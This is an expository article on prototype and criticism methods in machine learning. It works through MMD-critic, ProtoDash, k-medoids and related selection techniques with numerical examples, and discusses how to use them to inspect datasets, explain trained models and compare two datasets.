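# Prototypes and criticisms: using examples to inspect data, explain trained models and build interpretable ones

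## What are prototypes and criticisms, and what are they used for?

In machine learning, a prototype is an example that represents many others in a dataset, and a criticism is an example that the chosen prototypes represent poorly. Researchers use these examples to describe large datasets, to explain trained models, and to build models that decide by comparing a new input with stored examples. In each case the explanation consists of examples a person can inspect, such as photographs or patient records, whereas other methods give a table of weights or a set of rules.

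Suppose a folder holds a thousand photographs of spaniels. Most show a single dog in daylight, still and facing the camera. A few of these, picked to cover the usual colours and poses, would give a newcomer a fair idea of the folder. These are prototypes. But the folder also holds some black-and-white pictures, dogs in mid-leap and dogs in Halloween costumes. A newcomer who saw only the prototypes would have no reason to expect these, so a few of them are included as criticisms. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argued for showing both kinds of example together. They tried their selection method on similar pictures, of two dog breeds from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. In the results that Jitkrittum (2017) reproduced for a reading group, the criticisms for one breed included a black-and-white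 picture and dogs in motion, and those for the other included dogs in costumes.

A prototype differs from an average, which may resemble none of the examples. Averaging the thousand photographs pixel by pixel gives a brownish smear that doesn't look like a dog. Similarly, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 have a mean of 6, which is far from all of them, while 2 and 10 would be good prototypes. But the word is also used more loosely. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for explaining models that analyze tissue slides, uses it for the centroid of a cluster (the mean of its members), the real example nearest to that centroid, and a prototype that a network learns during training. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) more strictly requires a cluster's prototype to equal one of the observations. The distinction matters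 because anyone can inspect a real photograph, whereas a centroid or a learned list of numbers must first be turned back into a picture or replaced by the nearest real example, and either step can mislead. A prototype can also be only part of an example. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) uses the word both for complete instances and for parts, such as a beak in a photograph or a few columns of a table with a range of values for each.

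A criticism is an example that the chosen prototypes represent poorly, so it need not be an outlier, which lies far from the rest of the data whatever the prototypes are. If sixty of the thousand spaniels wear similar costumes, their pictures form a group, and a detector that looks for isolated points may well miss them. They are still good candidates for criticisms as long as no prototype wears a costume, but they stop being so once a costumed spaniel is added to the prototypes. Kim and colleagues described their costume pictures as "unusual, but potentially frequent". The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models*, a short guide for practitioners, calls criticisms "outliers or edge cases that are poorly represented by the prototypes". This description includes the dependence on prototypes, though the word "outliers" fits a single odd picture better than a group of sixty. An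 anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the 2016 paper, glossed criticisms as "negative examples", which is less accurate. A negative example of a spaniel would be a terrier or a cat, whereas a spaniel in a witch's hat is still a spaniel and so belongs in a description of the folder.

Several other methods also explain by example. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys them and distinguishes them by how each example relates to the input and the model. A nearest neighbour is the stored example most similar to a particular input, and a counterfactual example is the closest one for which the model gives a different answer. Both change with the input, while a set of prototypes represents a class or a whole dataset. An influential training example is one whose removal would most change the trained model, and it can easily be an unusual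 case that doesn't represent any others.

### Where the idea comes from

The use of prototypes comes partly from case-based reasoning, an approach in artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by looking up an old one. Poché and colleagues describe its usual cycle: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise that solution where it does not fit, and retain whatever may help next time. Kim, Rudin and Shah trace the approach to studies of how people decide, including field studies of experienced fire officers, who match a new fire to typical cases in which certain actions usually work. They also note that case-based reasoning needs past cases with their solutions attached and does not find the structure of a dataset by itself. A method that sorts unlabelled data into clusters and picks a representative of each can find that structure.

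The other root is the psychology of categories. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch proposed that people decide whether something is a bird by comparing it with a representative bird rather than consulting a definition. On a rival account, they compare it with many remembered birds, which psychologists call exemplars. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) compares these models with methods that engineers had developed for shrinking a dataset to a small reference set, under names such as "instance selection" and "data editing". Psychologists use "prototype" in a slightly different sense from engineers, usually to mean a summary with average or frequent features, which is closer to the centroid than to the photograph.

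Writers on explanation rely heavily on this psychology. Karolczak and Stefanowski, who want prototypes used more widely for data in tables, argue that comparison with a typical case comes naturally to people and spares them the mental arithmetic needed to interpret a list of feature weights. Even if they are right, seeing the typical case may not help a person understand a model better, since the model may sort its inputs on quite different grounds. Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that the cognitive benefits "remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings".

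Kim, Khanna and Koyejo drew on the same psychology to warn that people who reason from examples also over-generalise from them. In a talk on the paper, Kim and colleagues asked the audience to imagine receiving a billion images and having to say what the data are like. Prototypes show the majority, and the viewer assumes the rest are similar, so the collection looks simpler than it is. Prototypes alone are, in the paper's words, "rarely sufficient to represent the gist of the complexity". This is hard to dispute, because a short list of typical cases must leave out the untypical ones. Kim and colleagues also argue that adding a handful of criticisms corrects the viewer's picture, but only experiments on people can settle that.

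### Where similarity is measured

To say that one photograph represents another well or badly presupposes some measure of how alike they are. The usual tool is a kernel, a function that takes two examples and returns a similarity score. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two examples, treated as points, and γ is a positive number that sets how fast similarity falls off with distance. Two identical examples score 1, and the score sinks towards 0 as they move apart.

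Raw pixel values are poor coordinates for comparing photographs, because shifting a dog slightly to the left changes most of them without changing what the picture shows. Researchers therefore often pass each photograph through a neural network, a model built from layers of adjustable arithmetic, and use the list of numbers that one of the later layers outputs. This list is the photograph's embedding, and the space of all such lists is the embedding space, or latent space. Photographs whose embeddings are close together are treated as similar. In the 2016 experiment, each dog picture had an embedding of 2,048 numbers.

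Suppose a photograph of a spaniel on grass has the embedding (1.0, 2.0), one of a spaniel on a sofa has (1.5, 2.0), and one of a spaniel in costume has (3.0, 2.0). With γ = 1, the first and second photographs score exp(−0.25), about 0.78, while the first and third score exp(−4), about 0.02. The first photograph therefore represents the second well but the third poorly, which makes the third a likely criticism. With γ = 0.1, the scores become 0.98 and 0.67, so the costumed dog appears fairly well represented. A different network might have the same effect by placing the costumed dog close to the others, if its training did not require it to distinguish clothes.

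The choice of distance also matters. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) propose a set of scores for comparing prototype methods, based on straight-line distance. They reject cosine similarity, a common alternative, because it compares only the directions of two points from the origin, so (1, 1) and (10, 10) get the highest possible similarity although they are almost 13 units apart. Tables that mix numbers with categories are harder still, because it is not obvious how many dollars of income should count for as much as a change of occupation. Karolczak and Stefanowski list this as an open problem and say that standard distances fail to capture which rows a model treats alike.

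When a similarity measure is used for explanation, the main consideration is whether it reflects only the data or also how the model represents them. Poché and colleagues point out that distances between raw inputs give information about the data but little about how a model works. One way to take the model into account is to measure distance in its latent space. Even then, a person may misread the result. For example, someone shown two red, round objects may think they were matched by colour when the network relied on shape.

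### Three uses

Poché and colleagues divide the uses of prototypes and criticisms into three, according to what the examples explain. The simplest is data-centric interpretability, which explains the dataset itself. It does not require a predictive model, and if a network supplies the embeddings, they are used only to measure how similar the examples are. The Turing Institute's guide gives the case of a shop's transaction records, where the prototypes might be customers who make frequent small purchases and the criticisms might be bulk buyers or people who spent a great deal once. Such a description is false if it misstates what the data contain, for instance because a sizeable group of customers has neither a prototype nor a criticism, or because the similarity measure misses the difference that matters. Typical examples show what a model could have learned from the data, not necessarily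 what it did learn, so the guide claims too much when it suggests that typical scans from a medical dataset help radiologists understand "what the model considers 'normal'".

A post-hoc explanation, which is made after a model is trained, has to close that gap, and Poché and colleagues describe more than one way to try. An analyst can select prototypes and criticisms from the data as before, run the model on them and look for mistakes. The choice of examples then doesn't depend on the model. The outputs show how the model handles those examples, but the analyst may be wrong to infer that it handles the hundreds of similar cases in the same way. Alternatively, the analyst can use the model to select the examples, by choosing prototypes in its latent space or by using its outputs, as M-PEER does for models that predict quantities. This ties the examples more closely to the model, but distances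 in the chosen layer may still reflect features that later layers ignore. Kim and colleagues did not attempt this in 2016; their talk lists kernels that depend on the model under "future work".

The danger in post-hoc use is that the explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it poorly matches what the model computes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey that covers prototypes among other kinds of explanation, paraphrases an explanation by prototypes as "you were classified like these cases". This is at best loosely true of an ordinary neural network. The network was trained on such cases, but it does not compare the input with any of them when it makes a decision.

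A model that is interpretable by design uses prototypes to make its decisions. The simplest example is the nearest-prototype classifier, which gives a new input the label of the stored prototype with the highest kernel score with it. It doesn't use criticisms. More elaborate versions include part-prototype networks, which compare pieces of an image with learned pieces. The aim is again to explain a model's decision, but here the prototypes are part of the model, so removing one can change its answers. Monke and colleagues therefore treat explanations from such models as complete by construction, because the explanation and the model are the same thing. They still score correctness separately, and rightly, because errors can arise in at least two ways. The displayed image may poorly represent the numbers the model compared, and the viewer may see a different similarity from the one the model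 used.

Readers can easily mistake an accurate explanation of a bad model for a false one. Karolczak and Stefanowski mention an image classifier that relied on car reflectors in the background to identify a species of bird. A prototype that included a reflector would accurately show why the classifier shouldn't be trusted. A tidier prototype, with the bird in the middle of the frame, would be misleading because it would hide the classifier's reliance on reflectors.

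## How are prototypes and criticisms chosen from a dataset?

The quickest way to pick a few examples from a dataset is to draw them at random. A few photographs drawn from the thousand spaniels might be fairly typical, but *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* points out that a given photograph may not resemble any of them, particularly when the data fall into several groups or have many coordinates. Selection methods therefore define a score for how well a set of examples represents the rest, and search for a set with a good score. The search has to be approximate because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten photographs from a thousand.

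### k-medoids

The simplest such method, k-medoids, picks k real examples, the medoids, so that the other examples lie as close as possible to their nearest medoid. It minimises

Σᵢ min_{j∈S} d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where S is the set of medoids and d is the distance between two examples. Suppose a dataset consists of four points on a line: A at 0, B at 1, C at 2 and D at 6. With one medoid, the total distance is 9 for A, 7 for B, 7 for C and 15 for D, so B and C tie. If the distances are squared first, C wins with 21 against 27 for B, because squaring gives more influence to the long distance to D. With two medoids, B and D are best, with a total distance of only 2.

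On real data, programs usually search greedily. They start with the best single example, then add whichever one improves the score most until they have k. *Alike Parts* (2026), which develops prototype explanations for data in tables, reports that established selection algorithms typically treat the task as a variation of k-medoids and solve it greedily. The paper's own method compares every pair of examples, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. A thousand examples make about half a million pairs, and a million make about half a trillion.

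k-medoids gives no criticisms. An analyst could list the examples farthest from their medoids, but like other ways of detecting outliers, this might miss the costumed spaniels.

### How MMD-critic chooses prototypes

Kim and colleagues designed their method, MMD-critic, to find both kinds of example. It compares the distribution of the prototypes with that of the whole dataset. Imagine that each example raises a bump over its own position, with the height of the bump at any other position given by the kernel. The average of all n bumps is a landscape that is high where the data are dense. The average of the m prototypes' bumps is a second landscape, and good prototypes make the two nearly the same. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how far apart they are:

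MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term is the average similarity between examples in the dataset, the second is twice the average similarity between the dataset and the prototypes, and the third is the average similarity among the prototypes. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean over the dataset and its mean over the prototypes, across a family of smooth functions that the kernel defines.

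The first term doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. Minimising MMD² is therefore the same as maximising

J(S) = (2/nm) Σᵢ Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Jitkrittum calls the two parts relevance and redundancy. Prototypes score well if they are similar to many examples and badly if they are similar to one another. MMD-critic maximises J greedily, adding one prototype at a time.

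In the four-point example, the kernel exp(−d²/2) gives a similarity of 0.607 between A and B and between B and C. The similarity between A and C is 0.135, and D's similarity to each of the others is close to zero. The table shows J for each point when it is the only prototype, followed by the scores that MMD-critic uses to find criticisms.

| Point | Average similarity to all four points | J as the only prototype | Witness value if B is the prototype | Witness value if B and D are the prototypes |
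|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | 0.435 | −0.129 | −0.171 | 0.132 |
| B (1) | 0.553 | 0.107 | (prototype) | (prototype) |
| C (2) | 0.436 | −0.129 | −0.171 | 0.132 |
| D (6) | 0.250 | −0.500 | 0.250 | (prototype) |

B has the highest J, so it becomes the first prototype. B tied with C under k-medoids, but here D hardly affects the choice because the kernel is already almost zero at a distance of 4. If the analyst allows a second prototype, adding D raises J to 0.303, while adding A or C would raise it only to about 0.19.

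The pair A and C, which leaves D without a prototype nearby, also scores 0.303. When half of the examples are prototypes, the landscape of the whole dataset lies midway between the landscapes of the prototypes and the remaining examples, so either half matches it equally well. The total distance used by k-medoids does differ between the pairs: it is 2 for B and D and 5 for A and C. Prototypes with a low MMD have about the right distribution overall, but some examples may still have no prototype near them.

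The prototype step was not especially new. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* describes it as a version, limited to a fixed set of candidates, of kernel herding, an older greedy method for summarising a distribution. A NeurIPS reviewer also saw no qualitative difference from earlier distance-based methods.

### How it chooses criticisms

The criticism step looks for places where the two landscapes differ. It uses the witness function,

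f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ_{j∈S} k(x, xⱼ),

which is the height of the data's landscape at x minus the height of the prototypes' landscape. A positive value means that the data are denser around x than the prototypes suggest, and a negative value means that the prototypes exaggerate the density there. MMD-critic ignores the sign and looks for examples where the value is large in size.

When B is the only prototype, D is the criticism because its witness value is 0.250, while those of A and C are 0.171 in absolute value. If D becomes the second prototype, A and C have almost equal values of 0.132, and one of them becomes the criticism. Whether D is a prototype or a criticism therefore depends only on how many prototypes the analyst asks for.

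Ignoring the sign can select criticisms that are close to a prototype. If the analyst keeps B as the only prototype and asks for two criticisms, the second is A or C. Both are right next to B, so few people would say that B represents them badly. Their values are negative because using B as the only prototype overestimates the density around them. An analyst who wants only under-represented examples should keep the sign and look for large positive values.

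The same NeurIPS reviewer thought that the criticism step amounted to outlier selection, and objected that Kim and colleagues had not compared it with any existing outlier detector. The way the witness function ranks pictures partly answers this. In a folder of a thousand photographs, a single picture unlike all the others has a witness value of about 0.001, since only its own bump contributes. If sixty spaniels wear nearly identical costumes and no prototype does, each of their pictures has a value of about 0.06. The witness function therefore ranks the spaniels far above the single unusual picture, which an outlier detector would tend to rank first.

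If MMD-critic used the witness function alone, however, it might return several almost identical costume pictures. It therefore maximises

Σ_{l∈C} |f(x_l)| + log det K_C,

where C is the set of criticisms and K_C is the table of similarities among them. The determinant, det K_C, is a single number computed from this table, and it shrinks as the criticisms become more alike. For two criticisms with similarity s, it is 1 − s², so its logarithm is 0 if they are unrelated, −0.29 if s is 0.5, and −3.9 if s is 0.99. Two identical criticisms would give minus infinity, so the method never picks both.

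These penalties are large compared with typical witness values, and the formula has no weight to balance the two. A second costume picture with a similarity of 0.3 to the first would add 0.06 to the sum but incur a penalty of 0.09. The lone oddity adds only 0.001 but has almost no penalty, so it scores higher than the second costume picture. In a large dataset, the diversity term may therefore favour isolated examples after the first few criticisms, whereas the witness function disfavours them. This is an inference from the formula, and Jitkrittum's slides list the effect of removing the term as an open question. *KITE* (2025), which selects examples to include in a prompt, also uses a log-determinant to encourage diversity, but it adds a constant to each diagonal entry of the similarity table, which keeps the penalty finite even for identical examples.

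In *MARGIN*, Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017) find prototypes and criticisms together instead of in two steps. They link each example to its nearest neighbours, then remove the example and those neighbours from the dataset. The example's score is the MMD between the remaining data and the same data with the example added back. Examples whose scores differ sharply from their neighbours' become criticisms, and prototypes come from areas where the scores agree. They tested the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits by training a classifier on the criticisms alone. The classifier made significantly more errors with their criticisms than with those from MMD-critic. They count this as a success because they think good criticisms should be unusual and so make poor training data. But illegible or mislabelled digits would pass the same test, so it does not show that the criticisms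 are informative.

### Does the greedy search come with a guarantee?

A greedy search never removes an example it has chosen, so it can miss the best set. For three prototypes, it keeps B and D and adds A, for a J of 0.358, whereas A, C and D would score 0.384. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which applies greedy selection to benchmarks for AI models, gives three conditions that limit such losses. The empty set must score 0. Adding an example must never lower the score (monotonicity). The gain from adding a particular example must never grow as the set gets larger (submodularity). If all three hold, a 1978 theorem guarantees that the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Ji Gao (2017), in slides on the MMD-critic paper, adds that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

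One form of k-medoids, called facility location, meets all three conditions. It adds up each example's similarity to its nearest prototype, so a new prototype contributes only where it improves on the existing ones. J does not meet them in general. In the four-point example, J is 0 for the empty set and −0.129 for A alone, so adding an example can lower the score. The gain from adding an example can also increase as the set grows, since adding D to the empty set lowers J by 0.500, but adding it to B raises J by 0.197.

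Kim and colleagues proved that J is monotone and submodular if the kernel meets four conditions, which Jitkrittum sets out:

- No similarity is negative.
- Every example has the same positive similarity, k*, to itself.
- Each example's similarities to all the others add up to less than k*.
- No two different examples have a similarity above k*/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

The last condition is very strict. For four points, the limit is 1/85 of k*, or about 0.012, but A and B have a similarity of 0.607. For a thousand examples, the limit is about one billionth of k*. Zoltán Szabó (2017), in another set of slides on the paper, gives a looser limit that depends on the number of prototypes. For ten prototypes from a thousand examples, this limit is about 0.0007, still far below the similarity of two spaniel photographs under any useful kernel.

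A narrow enough Gaussian kernel does satisfy the conditions, as long as no two examples are identical. The documentation of Xplique's *MMDCritic*, a software implementation, says only that the Gaussian kernel meets the requirement. This is misleading, because it holds only at widths where the kernel is almost useless for choosing prototypes. At those widths, different examples have almost no similarity, even if both are photographs of spaniels, and J for any set of m examples is close to k*(2/n − 1/m). With k* equal to 1 and similarities below the one-billionth limit, every set of ten photographs from a thousand scores about −0.098. The best and worst sets differ by only a few billionths, so the kernel cannot distinguish good prototypes from bad ones. This is again an inference from the formula; Kim and colleagues do not state it.

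Under such a kernel, J is also negative for any non-empty set smaller than half of the dataset, so the empty set scores higher than every short list of prototypes. The theorem assumes that this cannot happen. Even where the guarantee held, it would only loosely limit MMD. In the four-point example, a pair with 63% of the best J would have an MMD² of 0.227, about twice the best pair's 0.115. The case for greedy selection in MMD-critic therefore rests on its performance in practice, such as its competitive accuracy in classifying handwritten digits.

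### ProtoDash and the weights of prototypes

MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight. With B and D as prototypes, D makes up half of the summary, although it is only a quarter of the data. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, correct this by giving each prototype its own weight. Their method chooses weights wⱼ of zero or more to maximise

Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ),

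where μⱼ is the average similarity of candidate j to the dataset.

ProtoDash starts with no prototypes and adds the candidate with the largest μ. It then computes the best weights for the current set and calculates μⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢk(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every other candidate. This is the witness function with learned weights instead of equal ones. The candidate with the largest value is the most under-represented and might otherwise have served as a criticism, but ProtoDash makes it the next prototype and repeats the procedure.

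In the four-point example, it picks B and then D, with weights of about 0.553 and 0.250. These weights reduce MMD² from 0.115 to 0.050. Weighting also breaks the tie between this pair and the pair A and C, which has an MMD² of 0.084 with its best weights.

A later version of the paper, *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2017), explains that the weights must not be negative because a representative example with a negative weight would confuse users. Gurumoorthy and colleagues also propose finding criticisms in the same framework, as the examples farthest from the prototypes or those with the least weight. These two criteria can select different examples, because an example with a small weight can itself be a prototype.

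ProtoDash works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, so it avoids MMD-critic's strict conditions, but its guarantee is weaker. Its score is never negative and never falls when a prototype is added, since the new weight can be zero. However, the score is only weakly submodular: the gain from adding a prototype may grow as others are added, but only to a limited extent. A number γ measures this extent and is at least 1 for a truly submodular score. A slower version, ProtoGreedy, is guaranteed to reach a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best score, and ProtoDash a fraction 1 − e^(−3cγ/4C), where c and C depend on the kernel matrix. If two examples are nearly identical, c is close to zero. With a similarity of 0.99 between them, the bounds in the paper can fall below a ten-thousandth of the best score, so they are little use for a folder with near-duplicates.

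In the experiments, ProtoDash did about as well as ProtoGreedy and ran much faster. ProtoGreedy recomputes the weights for every candidate before choosing one, whereas ProtoDash recomputes them only after choosing one. On a retailer's customer records, ProtoDash was over three times as fast.

ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another, by measuring μ against the second. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They chose 200 prototypes from a fixed pool of 1,500 images to represent various target sets, in which a single digit made up between 10% and 100% of the images. When the target contained only one digit, ProtoDash chose almost exclusively that digit. MMD-critic's choices did not adapt to the target, but the comparison was unfair because the published method summarises only the pool. When Gurumoorthy and colleagues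 modified it to take the target into account, its results improved but remained worse than ProtoDash's.

Weights may not help explanation. In *UniPROT*, Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) argue that people find weighted prototypes hard to interpret, and that rare classes tend to get prototypes with low weights. They show that k-medoids also has implicit weights, because each medoid stands for a different share of the data. B, for example, stands for three of the four points and D for one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, these shares were consistently skewed. An earlier method, *SPOT*, also learns unequal weights. It minimises the optimal transport distance, which is the least total cost of moving the prototypes' weight to match the data distribution.

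UniPROT uses the same distance but makes every prototype represent an equal share of the data. With ten prototypes for a thousand photographs, each represents a hundred. The algorithm assigns the first prototype the hundred photographs most similar to it, then looks for the candidate most similar to a hundred of the remaining photographs. Chanda and colleagues prove the 63% guarantee for an exact version of this search, but the faster approximation has a weaker guarantee.

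They then used the prototypes to classify images from datasets with rare classes, including digits in which two classes made up only 3% or 5% each. UniPROT was more accurate than k-medoids on the rare classes. This supports the claim that equal shares help rare classes, but because the test used a classifier, it isn't evidence that people understand equal prototypes better. Equal shares can also mislead, as D's half of the summary shows. A display of unweighted prototypes should at least show how many examples each one stands for.

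### Kernel width and the number of prototypes

The width of the kernel can change which examples are chosen. At the width used so far (γ = 0.5 in the Gaussian formula), B is the first prototype and D is the criticism. With a much wider kernel (γ = 0.02), all the points are fairly similar to each other, and C becomes the prototype, as it did in k-medoids with squared distances. The criticism is then B, right beside C, with a witness value of −0.088, compared with −0.021 for D. With a very narrow kernel (γ = 10), all four points have a J of −0.500 to three decimals, and whichever becomes the prototype, the other three have witness values of about 0.250. The choice of both prototype and criticism is therefore nearly arbitrary.

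Gurumoorthy and colleagues set the width by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. This is straightforward when there are predictions to check, but with unlabelled photographs there are none. It is sensible to run the selection at several widths and be wary of prototypes and criticisms that appear at only one. If the examples have labels, the kernel can use them too. Kim and colleagues also tried a version that sets the similarity between examples of different classes to zero.

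Even with a good width, rare extremes have little effect on the MMD under a Gaussian kernel. *FAST* (2025), a paper on choosing small training sets, proves that two distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD under a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel and still differ greatly in their higher moments, which are quantities such as the variance that depend strongly on extreme values. Suppose one person in a table of 10,000 incomes earns a fortune. Leaving out this person changes the MMD by at most about 0.00014, however large the fortune, but it can change the average income a great deal. The witness function may not flag this person either, because one example contributes so little to it. An analyst who cares about extremes needs to look for them separately.

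The usual way to set the number of prototypes is to stop when adding another barely improves the score. ProtoDash can do this automatically if given a minimum improvement. In the experiments of Gurumoorthy and colleagues, the improvement became small after about 200 prototypes for MNIST, 10 for each of 40 health questionnaires, and 1.5 million for the retailer's customer records. The retailer's set, which is too large for anyone to inspect, was used to train a predictor. When prototypes are meant as explanations, people are usually willing to look at fewer than the score would justify. A small first gain is not a reliable reason to stop, though. In the four-point example, the second prototype raised J by more than the first did.

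### Large datasets

Comparing every pair of examples becomes impractical for large datasets. A kernel matrix for a million photographs has 10¹² entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. ProtoDash needs fewer comparisons among the prototypes, but it still begins by comparing each candidate with every example in the target. Running the selection on a random sample reduces the work, but the result then depends partly on the sample. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* describes selecting examples from two random samples of 250 portraits from the same collection of American school yearbooks. The two selections had no photograph in common, so the individual faces in such a summary matter less than the range of faces.

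Recent research offers better ways to shrink a dataset before anyone looks at it. *Stationary MMD Points* (2025) notes that, for many common kernels, greedy minimisation of MMD has a slower proven rate of improvement than random sampling. This reflects only what researchers have been able to prove, so greedy selection does not necessarily do worse in practice. Kernel thinning, an alternative, has a proven rate faster than random sampling. *Conditional Distribution Compression via the Kernel Conditional Mean Embedding* (2025) explains that kernel thinning first splits the data into smaller sets that each resemble the whole, then swaps examples in and out of the best one to reduce the MMD further.

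The original form of kernel thinning is slow. *Weighted quantization using MMD* (2025) leaves it out of its MNIST comparison because it would take too long. Newer versions run in time roughly proportional to the number of examples. *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) uses one to reduce N points to about √N, with an error of roughly 1/√N in the averages of functions that suit the kernel. This would reduce a million photographs to a thousand, with an error of around 0.001 if constants and logarithms are ignored. A random thousand would have an error of around 0.03. A thousand photographs are still too many to show a reader, but MMD-critic or ProtoDash could easily choose ten prototypes from them.

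The conditions for these newer results also suit the task better. *Low-Rank Thinning* (2025) studies using thinned data to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. It proves that if the kernel matrix has low rank, the test can run in near-linear time and still detect differences as small as the full, quadratic-time test can. Low rank roughly means that a few underlying patterns account for most of the similarities between examples, as they might in a folder of spaniel photos with a few common poses and colours. MMD-critic's guarantee requires almost the opposite, that no example resembles any other, but a few prototypes can't summarise such a dataset well.

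Kernel thinning keeps only examples that are already in the dataset. *Stationary MMD Points* treats this as a limitation, because a better summary may exist outside the dataset, and moves its points freely to find one. This helps when calculating averages but not when showing people prototypes, since the new points are not real photographs.

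## What do prototypes and criticisms reveal about a dataset, and what do they miss?

To inspect a dataset with prototypes and criticisms, an analyst converts every example into an embedding and runs a selection method such as MMD-critic or ProtoDash on the whole dataset or on one class at a time. The analyst looks at the prototypes to see the common cases and at the criticisms to see the exceptions. The selected examples show what kinds of example the dataset contains but not how many of each, so the analyst then assigns every example to its most similar prototype and counts the examples in each group.

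### Two breeds of dog

Kim and colleagues tried the first part of this procedure on their two ImageNet dog breeds. The criticisms included dogs in costume, but they don't show how common such pictures are, since the summary could include the same two whether the dataset holds two or two hundred. An analyst could find out by looking up the pictures most similar to each costume picture and counting how many also show a costume.

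Readers also need to know how many records each prototype represents. Karolczak's *Protree*, a software library for selecting prototypes, includes output for a diabetes dataset with five prototypes. The three prototypes for one class represent 41%, 17% and 14% of the held-out records, and the two for the other class represent 17% and 12%. Without these figures, a reader would probably assume that each prototype represented about a fifth of the data.

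However, every example has a nearest prototype, even if it is far away, so counts alone can hide a missing group. In one case from Monke and colleagues, a set of heartbeat recordings fell into six clusters but had only four prototypes, so at least two clusters had none. The average distance between the examples and their prototype helps expose such gaps. A plot of the embeddings in two dimensions may also help, but Monke and colleagues warn that the projection distorts distances, so a prototype can appear outside its own cluster.

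The results also depend on the embedding. Kim and colleagues took theirs from an existing image-recognition network, and a different network might have revealed other exceptions, such as puppies or watermarks. Jitkrittum notes that the effect of the embeddings has yet to be measured. Repeating the selection with a second network would show which criticisms remain.

### Comparing two datasets

No selection method can pick an example that the dataset doesn't contain. If the spaniel folder had no puppies, neither the prototypes nor the criticisms would include one, and nothing in the result would show that puppies were missing. Comparing the dataset with a second one can expose such a gap. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2025) describes three ways to compare two datasets through examples.

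The simplest way to compare two datasets using prototypes is to take prototypes from one and assign the examples in both to their nearest prototype. If 20% of real signals but only 5% of simulated ones are nearest to one prototype, the simulator produces too few signals of that kind. Babbar and colleagues also compare the average distance from examples to their prototype, since the second dataset may have the right share of examples assigned to a prototype, but those examples may resemble it less closely.

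Alternatively, an analyst can train a part-prototype network to tell the two datasets apart. The network learns separate prototypes for each dataset, and a person compares them. Training favors whatever separates the datasets, so the prototypes show how they differ and may not be typical of either.

For labelled tabular data, Babbar and colleagues also look for influential examples. These are the records in one dataset whose removal would most reduce the difference between the two datasets in how important each feature is for prediction. The table gives the main results of all three methods.

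| Datasets compared | Examples used | Main difference found |
|---|---|---|
| Census records of men and women | Nine prototypes built from combinations of age and education | Fewer women near the prototype of a graduate of about forty who earns over $50,000 |
| Real and simulated pulse signals | Prototypes learned from the real signals | Too many simulated signals near one prototype and too few near two others |
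| Human and machine speech | Four human and three machine prototypes, each a half-second clip | Humans pause before speaking and vary their pace; the machine starts at once and keeps a steady rhythm |
| Mammograms of denser and less dense breast tissue | Four prototypes for each dataset | Tissue density, and to some extent breast size |
| Pictures of office and household objects | 200 prototypes for each dataset | The kinds of object: all 30 office kinds and 34 of the 35 household kinds appeared |
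| Loan applicants with lower and higher credit scores | 50 influential applicants with higher scores | 44 of the 50 had defaulted despite long credit histories and almost no late payments |

The mammogram and object comparisons were tests with known answers, because Babbar and colleagues had built the datasets to differ in these ways. They repeated the mammogram comparison on five resampled versions of the data and reached the same conclusion each time. In the census case, a count already shows much of the difference, since 291 of 1,000 men but 101 of 1,000 women earned over $50,000. The prototypes also show the ages and levels of education at which the gap appears.

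The speech comparison is more interesting because Babbar and colleagues did not know in advance what they would find. They attribute the machine's steadier rhythm to a natural difference between people and synthetic voices, and suggest adding a random pause before the machine speaks. The prototypes correctly show that the two sets of recordings differ, but they don't show why. All the human recordings came from one collection, and the initial silence may reflect how its makers trimmed the files.

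The loan comparison shows why it helps to check an interpretation against counts. Babbar and colleagues call the applicants with scores above 70 the high-risk group, but their figures show that 26% of this group defaulted, compared with 67% of the other. The names appear to be the wrong way round. If so, the influential applicants make more sense, because they defaulted in a group that mostly repaid.

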